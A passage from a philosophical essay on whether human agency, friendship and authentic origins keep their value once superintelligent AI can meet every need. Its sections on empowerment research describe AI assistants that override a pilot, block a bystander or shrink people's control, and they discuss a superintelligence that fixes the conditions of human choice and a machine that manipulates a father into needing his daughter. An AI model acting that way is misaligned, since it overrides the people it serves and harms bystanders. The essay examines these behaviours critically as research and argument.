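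A safe word would show that she meant it, but almost anyone dying in a crevasse would use it. If the machine always responded, climbers would know they could get out whenever they liked, and the zone would lose its point. If it never responded, it would let someone die who was begging to live and whom it could easily save.

In Homer, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and orders them to ignore his pleas to be released. His crew can expect him to thank them afterwards, but the climber won't be alive to thank anyone. She had time to think when she gave her word, which is a reason to hold her to it, though she now knows far more about what dying there is like.

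Ordinary mountain rescue is less brutal. Helicopters fly when the weather allows and sometimes come too late, so climbers have a reason to be careful even though they can call for help. A machine could copy this with a fixed rule, such as answering calls only below 7,000 metres. People who wanted more danger could go higher, and some of them would die. Alexander suggests that politics in utopia would still have open issues like this one, and that arguing about them could give people something worthwhile to do.

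### Danger that someone chose to permit

*The Solved World* argues more generally that if a superintelligence decides which choices and dangers to leave to people, it has already determined the conditions of their agency. The essay calls the places that remain "enclosures" and compares the people in them to a slave whose generous master never punishes her. She is still a slave because everything depends on his goodwill.

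The danger in such a place can still be real. If park rangers could fence off a cliff but choose not to, a climber who falls from it still dies. But the danger would be fake if the machine admitted only climbers it had predicted would survive. They would be frightened and careful even though none of them was going to die. To keep the danger real, the machine has to admit people without checking whether they will survive. That looks irresponsible in a helper that could easily check, though a climber might insist that it not check.

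The comparison with slavery is stronger as an argument about freedom. People can vote against a parks service or take it to court. If the machine could close the zone at any time and nobody could stop it, the woman would be climbing only with its permission, even if the danger were real. People could try to prevent the machine from controlling the zone, but *The Solved World* doubts that they could design and maintain limits on something they don't fully understand.

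### Turning agency into a number

Some AI researchers have tried to make agency the target. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. In symbols,

E(s) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

where s is the present state, A is what she does and S is the state that follows. The bracket is the mutual information from the equation for flow, here between her action and what follows it, and the maximum covers every way she might choose her actions.

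Suppose a hiker can take any of four paths from a hut, each leading to a different valley. If the paths are reliable, her empowerment is log2 4, or two bits. If bad weather sends her to a wrong valley 30 per cent of the time, with each wrong valley equally likely, her empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits. If a helper redirects every path to the prettiest valley, it falls to zero, even if she would have gone there anyway.

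Empowerment captures much of what is wrong with making up the man's shortfall. Suppose he can choose among the four levels of work in the table. If the AI waits until the end of the year and pays the difference, his choice carries no information about his total. With the unconditional gift, it carries two bits. But empowerment depends only on what his choices can affect from now on. An AI that predicts the shortfall, pays it in advance and leaves would also give him two bits, because he could still work less than it expected. A system that maximised empowerment could therefore base its plans on predictions of what someone will do without lowering its score.

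### Assistants trained to empower people

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to guess the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded when the real goal was one of them. When it wasn't, the person reached the goal in only 55 per cent of trials that started in the middle of the grid, and the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for the assistant that guessed correctly.

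Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's training raised successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. The bonus roughly approximated empowerment by measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. Participants also gave the empowering copilot a higher average rating for the control it left them, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. When they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft that has landed can no longer reach other positions.

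Later researchers applied the idea to more complicated tasks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the influence people's actual behaviour has, rather than the most influence they could have. In one kitchen of a cooking game, an assistant trained this way helped a simulated cook score 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random. The experiments involved no real people.

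Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to programming. They trained a language model to complete code only as far as the next words were easy to predict, and to leave the decisions to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to a version without this training. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other version's. It also made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long, so people may simply have preferred fewer, shorter suggestions.

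The method assumes that nobody minds losing predictable work. That is reasonable for routine code in a programming contest, but on Everest nearly every step is predictable from the one before, so an assistant built on the same principle would do most of the woman's climb for her.

### Options nobody wants

Maximising empowerment can give people the wrong kind of control. Ten light switches allow 1,024 combinations, or ten bits, while the four paths from the hut offer only two bits. A machine could therefore score higher by blocking the paths and installing the switches. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose to give a person broad influence over things no goal requires, rather than an arrangement that lets her reach every goal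 she might have.

They also examine how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. If each button in a lift took her to the wrong floor, an observer who knew the wiring could still work out where she wanted to go, although she would never get there. A system that maximised this information would have no reason to repair the lift.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals she could reach if she tried. They take her chance of reaching each possible goal, discounted for delay, raise it to an exponent (they suggest two), add up the results and take the logarithm. Four certain goals give two bits. Four goals that she has an even chance of reaching count the same as one certain goal, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. This measure handles the broken lift, where her chance of reaching any floor she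 wants is zero, and the light switches, as long as nobody includes every pattern of lights among the goals. But somebody has to choose the goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system using such a measure can game that choice. They don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

Keeping even good options open can get in the way of living. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having the child. The same assistant would rather the woman wait in a busy airport than stand on a narrow ridge with one way up and one way down. It would also oppose her promise to go without rescue, because the promise is meant to remove an option.

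Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on small grids. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did more damage when they could also freeze the bystander, reducing the bystander's influence in 96 per cent of layouts. When the assistant took both people's empowerment into account, the bystander benefited but the user was less successful.

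### What people hand over now

People already hand some of their judgement to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, concludes that the assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower users. It also warns that optimising them for short-term satisfaction may train them to undermine people's longer-term power. These findings concern potential rather than actual harm, and the study calls for interviews and for research that follows users over several conversations.

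Chatbot users often feel more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), by researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic, drew on detailed observation of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked their continued use to a sense of greater agency. The researchers caution that this feeling may not bring material gains or lasting ability. A sample of 51 daily users also can't show how common the feeling is, since people who felt helpless because of chatbots may have stopped using them.

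Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI agent should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead and who should make the important decisions. Some of their reasons were practical, such as trust and money, but they also valued taking part in some activities for the experience. The study recommends letting people hand over the work but requiring the agent to get their approval at certain points. For example, a climber might let a machine book her flights and carry her tent but choose the route herself.

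### Agency and the three tests

Agency keeps its worth when goals are easy to achieve, at least for people who want it for its own sake, though it may affect fewer things. In a world of plenty, the man's extra $999,750 would buy him nothing he couldn't have anyway. But decisions about whom to live with, or whether to climb at all, would still affect a person's life.

A person's own agency does best on the test of whether anyone could have it without that person. A woman who asks a machine to choose her route has chosen to ask, but she hasn't chosen the route, even if the machine's route is better than the one she would have picked.

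Whether a person's agency survives an optimising helper depends on how the helper tries to promote it. A helper that maximises her options may stop her from using them, and one that plans around predictions of what she will do may decide where she ends up while leaving every option open. She keeps more control if the helper follows rules she understands, tells her what it is doing and can't change the rules without people's consent. Her agency then limits what the helper may do in pursuit of other goals, much as a rule against secret help did on the mountain. The helper will therefore sometimes have to let her make a serious mistake that it could have prevented.

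## Whether other people and real origins can be supplied

A machine that leaves the woman on Everest to make her own decisions can also leave other people to decide how they feel about her. Suppose an old friend knits her a hat for the climb. The hat and his affection matter to her partly because they come from him, so nothing a machine made or did itself could fully replace them.

### Why a copy falls short

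If she loses the hat at base camp, the machine could make another, identical down to the dropped stitches. The new hat would be just as warm, but her friend wouldn't have spent his evenings on it. Like Lincoln's pen, the first hat is valuable because of its history.

Friends are hard to replace for a similar reason. If a woman loved a friend only for his good qualities, she would have reason to swap him for anyone who had more of them. Nozick wrote in *The Examined Life* (1989) that people in love don't want to trade up in this way. The philosopher Niko Kolodny's explanation is that love partly consists in valuing a relationship, which includes a shared past. A stranger may be funnier and kinder than her friend, but he didn't sit with her in hospital when she was nineteen. An exact copy of her friend would remember sitting with her, even though it was her friend who did.

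A copy may have a better claim than this suggests. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's memories and character, whatever causes it. If her friend died on the mountain and a machine rebuilt him with both intact, Parfit's view would give her some reason to accept the new man as her friend. People's judgements about objects depend on how the copy was made. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a study in which 37 students read about an object that was exactly duplicated and then destroyed. They were less likely to accept the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool, but more likely to accept a duplicate artwork if the original artist had made it. The study was very small, and nobody has repeated it with friends instead of objects.

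An optimiser can still help a friendship to start. If two people would get on, it could put them in the same tent. Their friendship would be real because each of them would have come to care about the other, which the optimiser couldn't do for them.

Being needed is less secure than being loved, because a machine can meet some needs, such as a father's need for someone to carry his shopping. Bostrom's fifth defence therefore depends on needs that only one person can meet, such as the father's wish for his daughter to visit. A robot's visit wouldn't satisfy that wish, but he may want fewer visits from her once machines are better company.

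### Originals and effort

Experiments suggest that people care where things come from, at least in art. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments on why people value original artworks more than identical duplicates, and found support for two explanations. People see the original as a unique creative act, and they value an object more if the artist touched it, an effect called contagion. Boston Review gives the example of the last polystyrene cup Elvis Presley drank from.

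Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two of the experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. Those who heard that two artists had painted it by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who heard that one artist had copied the other gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one. In the other experiment, 256 people read about either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. Those who read about the sculpture valued it much more if the sculptor had worked by hand instead of with machinery, but this made far less difference for the furniture.

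Some participants may have been guessing what the objects would sell for. The legal scholar Adler (2023) argues that the art market depends on a "norm of authenticity" that is often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction everyone has agreed on. If so, the experiments may partly measure how well people know the market's rules. But those rules don't explain why the woman would want her first hat back, since neither hat would sell for much. Belief in contagion may also involve some magical thinking, although *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that this wouldn't make it plainly irrational to value an artist's touch.

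People may also value a handmade thing for the effort that went into it. Kruger and colleagues reported in 2004 that people rated a poem more highly if they thought it took 18 hours to write instead of 4, and found a similar effect with paintings. They called this the effort heuristic, because people seemed to use effort as a clue to quality. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, reports that Ziano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the result for paintings but not the one for the poem, and got mixed results when they tried the poem again. *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) found that what people infer from effort is easy to change, for example by first suggesting that good art takes talent.

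The effort heuristic treats effort as a clue to quality, so it gives the woman no reason to prefer her friend's hat if she can see that the machine's is better made. She may still value his effort because it shows how much he cares about her, which a better hat from a machine wouldn't show.

### The same words from a person or a machine

Messages of sympathy allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the words the same and change only who people think wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 people in total. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply. They found it more empathic and supportive if they believed a person had written it.

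In the first study, this effect was d = 0.34, meaning the two groups' average ratings were about a third of a standard deviation apart. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed in a human author would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. Zhao (2025) repeated the study with a newer AI model and 272 people for a Stanford course project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, and found d = 0.47. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the effect may not have grown.

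The effect also depended on the kind of sympathy. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when a reply focused on understanding the person's feelings, but a clear difference when the reply expressed care or shared those feelings. Some participants even chose to wait for a human to read their story when they would get no reply at all, so a machine could not have attracted them by writing better.

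In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between a human and an AI system, then showed them a reply that really came from that source. Across four studies with 691 people, participants chose a human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI replies higher. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where students had written the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 when the human replies came from crisis responders and others whose replies had been rated highly for empathy.

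These results are compatible with Rubin's. People give a message more credit if they think a person wrote it, but an AI system can sometimes make up for this by expressing sympathy better than most strangers do. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes a study in which it didn't. People preferred AI therapy transcripts until they learned which ones were human, and then rated the human ones much higher.

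Origin matters less for other kinds of message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved people's views by an average of almost 10 points out of 100. Telling readers that an AI system rather than a person had written a message changed this effect by about one point, which could easily be chance. The soundness of a policy argument doesn't depend on who makes it, whereas sympathy is supposed to come from someone who cares.

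All the human replies in these experiments came from strangers, or seemed to. Wenger and colleagues point out that a reply from someone the person already knows might compare differently with a machine's. The woman's friend may write a clumsier message than the machine, but he can mention the hospital, and she knows he was there.

### Whether the preference could fade

Some evidence suggests that the preference for human origins starts early in life. Newman (2019) cites research in which children as young as three or four cared more about what an artist had intended to draw than about what the drawing looked like. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) cite a study in which children already valued originals over duplicates. These children probably hadn't learned the rules of the art market, though they could have learned the preference from their parents.

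Adults seem to hold the preference more strongly when they can concentrate. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 randomly labelled images. An AI label lowered the ratings by only 0.18 points on average, but did so quite consistently (d = 0.51, based on differences within each person, so not directly comparable with Rubin's figure). *Where does the bias begin?* found a bias about four times larger when people could concentrate than when they were also doing a demanding mental task. This suggests that the preference isn't just a reflex, though people who can concentrate may also be better able to work out which answer makes them sound cultured.

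Other evidence suggests the preference for human sympathy could fade. Wenger and colleagues mention research in which people became less averse to AI after good experiences with it. In two of their own studies, about a quarter of participants already chose AI sympathy most of the time. None of these experiments followed people for years, so they can't show how the preference will change.

Whether people will keep marking down sympathy from a machine depends on why they do it. They may think that nobody is there to care about them. In that case, they would change their minds if they became convinced that an AI system did care, even if their values stayed the same. The finding that labels matter most for replies about care supports this explanation. If they mark it down just because the author isn't human, the preference is more like a taste, and they may lose it as they get used to machines.

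Origin could also become less valuable to people who still care about it. Participants in Rubin's studies who suspected that a person had used AI to write a reply found it less empathic. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI systems write all of them. If AI systems wrote enough of other people's letters, a letter from the woman's friend could mean less to her even if he wrote every word himself, because she would have no way to be sure that he had.

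### Friends made to order

If people want someone who cares about them, a powerful enough machine might be able to make someone who does. In Iceman's novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, based on the cartoon series My Little Pony, a superintelligence called CelestAI aims to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She copies human minds into a virtual world, where they live as ponies, and creates a circle of friends for each of them. These friends are whole persons whose lives matter as much as anyone's, but each exists to suit one particular human.

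The writer John David Pressman uses the novella to illustrate a fear he calls existential ennui. He describes a world where machines satisfy every human desire at least as well as another human could. The woman might prefer a machine's company, but her friends might too, and then nobody would have much reason to put up with her. Pressman suggests that CelestAI could keep everyone company herself, but that most people would resent spending their lives beside someone so much better than they are, whereas new friends let them forget about her.

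In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky criticised a simpler version of this utopia, in which people have made-to-order partners without minds. He thought love between two minds is among the most complicated things humans do, so replacing it with something easier would make human life simpler in a bad way. The friends CelestAI creates avoid this objection because they have minds and can be as complicated as she likes.

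If the friends are persons, the woman's relationships with them could be real. A friend could worry when she was late and remember what she said last winter. After ten years, he would be as hard to replace as the friend who knitted the hat, and for the same reason.

CelestAI designed the friend to love the woman, but that alone doesn't show that his love is worth less. Natural selection shaped parents to love their children, and few people think less of parental love for that. What CelestAI does afterwards matters more. An ordinary friend can get tired of the woman or tell her that she has become a bore. If CelestAI adjusts the designed friend whenever this starts to happen, his affection depends more on CelestAI's goal than on anything about the woman. CelestAI could instead let him leave, but then couldn't guarantee the friendship. He would also have his own claim to a good life, which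 might not include being the perfect friend for somebody else.

Pressman also describes everyone in this world as CelestAI in disguise, which is hard to reconcile with the friends being separate persons. If they have no minds of their own, the woman has spent ten years confiding in CelestAI without knowing it.

Either way, CelestAI can supply new friends without replacing the old one. The woman may still gradually stop calling him, and so lose him, because perfect company is always available. Iceman has since retracted the novella as a forecast, saying that language models learn human values from text and work nothing like CelestAI. Pressman thinks the retraction was premature, but the question about friendship would remain even if nobody built such a machine.

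### When a model is somebody

CelestAI creates people deliberately, but a machine might also create them by accident while trying to predict humans. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that looks for the most accurate model of the humans around it, including what they say about their own consciousness. He argued that the best model might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. For example, a very detailed model of Yudkowsky would think it was Yudkowsky, even if it was not him.

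Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm a machine could do to minds inside it. *Mindcrime introduction* explains that a model of a man called Fred could matter morally without being Fred, or even human. To find out whether Fred was unhappy, a machine might consider thousands or millions of possibilities, and some of its models might suffer.

This would complicate any attempt to design an ideal friend for the woman. Suppose a machine has a thousand designs and tests each one by simulating ten years of friendship with a detailed model of her. If the simulated friends and the models of her are persons, the machine has created two thousand people, all with claims on it, to choose one friend. Many would come to love each other before the machine switched them off at the end of the test.

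Some people doubt that simulations could be conscious. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated mind might likewise feel nothing. Others reply that thinking is more like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator still gets the right answer. A machine also may not need to simulate a person's brain in detail to predict her responses. TRIBE predicts brain responses to films from statistical patterns, and an old friend can guess what the woman will order for dinner.

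Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a test that never classifies a conscious mind as unconscious, even if it sometimes classifies an unconscious one as conscious. A machine could then run only the models that the test classified as unconscious, so it would sometimes have to use a cruder model and make worse predictions. Designing a reliable test would require a better understanding of consciousness than anyone has now.

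### Love, need and origin on the three tests

| What she values | Does it keep its worth when goals are cheap? | Is it impossible without the people involved? | Does it survive an optimiser aiming at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being loved by a particular person | Yes | Yes, it takes both of them | Yes, if both stay free to change their minds |
| Being needed by a particular person | Only if he needs her and not just her help | Yes, in that case | Doubtful, since the optimiser may create the need |
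| Having something that a particular person made | Yes, if she values it for who made it | Yes, he had to make it | Yes, if she can still tell who made it |

Love does well on these tests of how secure its value is, but they don't measure how many people will have it. If Pressman's fear came true, few people would still have friends, though a friendship could be worth as much as ever to those who did.

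The value of a thing's origin survives only if it rests on more than who came first. If a machine makes a discovery before a woman does, she can no longer be the first to make it, as Lederman feared. But a machine can't change the fact that her friend knitted the hat he gave her. It could even help protect the hat's value by keeping accurate records of who made what, though she would have to trust the records.

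Being needed is the easiest of the three to spoil. A machine optimised to make the woman feel needed could discourage her father's neighbours from calling round. He would then really need her visits, but only because the machine had made him lonely.
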